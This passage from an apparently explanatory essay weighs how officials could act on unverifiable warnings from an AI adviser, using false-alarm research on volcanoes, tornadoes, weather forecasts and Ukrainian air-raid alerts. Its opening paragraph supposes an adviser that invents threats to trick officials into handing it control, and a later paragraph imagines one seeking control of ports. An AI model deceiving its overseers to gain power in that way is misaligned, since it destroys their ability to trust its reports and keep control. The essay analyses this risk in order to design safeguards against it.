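But that calculation assumes the rule doesn't affect how often the adviser raises false alarms. Suppose the adviser learns that raising alarms helps it achieve its goals, and starts inventing a threat one week in ten. Its warnings would then be only 0.9% likely to be true, which is too low to justify even closing the laboratory. If the officials respond to a warning by handing over control, the adviser only has to deceive them once.

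Volcano research supports acting on weak warnings. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would have happened if authorities had acted on a machine-learning forecast. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, prompt closures could have avoided about 90% of the losses despite 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, the saving was 36%, assuming that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five costs $20 million. The Ontake result rests on a single eruption, and both results assume that people would have kept obeying the closures. More importantly, an AI adviser might change its behaviour in response to the officials' rule for when to act, whereas evacuations don't change how often a volcano erupts or how misleading its signals are.

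The officials can keep much of the benefit of both rules by separating the response to an alarm from any reward to the adviser. They could answer alarms they can't check only with measures that people carry out and that give the adviser no new powers. They would demand evidence from outside the adviser's control before taking any step that transfers power. An adviser that wanted control of the ports would then gain little from a false alarm, while a real warning would still get some response. This doesn't deter an adviser that wants disruption, or a company that feeds the adviser forged records to get a rival's laboratory closed.

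Penalties for false alarms are harder to design. If the officials punished every false alarm, they would also discourage an honest adviser from reporting a threat it thought 47% likely, because such warnings would be wrong more often than right. They should instead penalise forged evidence and stated probabilities that prove far too high over many cases.

### Do people stop responding after false alarms?

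Even honest false alarms could do damage if they led people to stop responding to warnings. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the evidence on how people respond is mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that a county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether residents took protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were in fact more likely to take shelter.

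An experiment shows cause and effect more clearly. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a game that 2,000 people in Britain played for ten rounds. In each round, players saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather. One group had false alarms in 48% of the first nine rounds, and the control group had them in 13%. When the last round brought a warning, the first group offered 305 points on average and the control group 330. The probability stated in the forecast had a larger effect than the history of false alarms, so officials have a reason to publish a probability with each warning.

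Fatigue can also come from living with alarms for a long time. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 smartphone alerts. An earlier version of the study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people sought shelter quickly but responded less as the war went on, and that the accuracy of the alerts didn't explain the decline. It estimates that a sustained response could have prevented another 8–15% of civilian casualties in the later periods.

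Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) gives a more optimistic summary of the research, saying that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond appropriately as long as they understand the basis for the warning. People can understand why a forecaster expected a storm that missed them, but it would be harder to understand why a superintelligence raised an alarm that nobody could check. After repeated false sirens in the American town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

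Forecasters could limit fatigue by warning less often. Roulston and Smith assume, without measuring it, that the share of people who obey rises in step with the warning threshold. Under that assumption, when protection is very cheap, the best threshold can be about 58% instead of nearly zero. But when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost.

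The officials can instead add fatigue to C. If each false alarm made the response to the next real threat 1% less effective, fatigue would add 1% of L to C, as much as the laboratory closure itself. That would double C and raise the threshold for the closure from 1% to 2%, still far below 47%.
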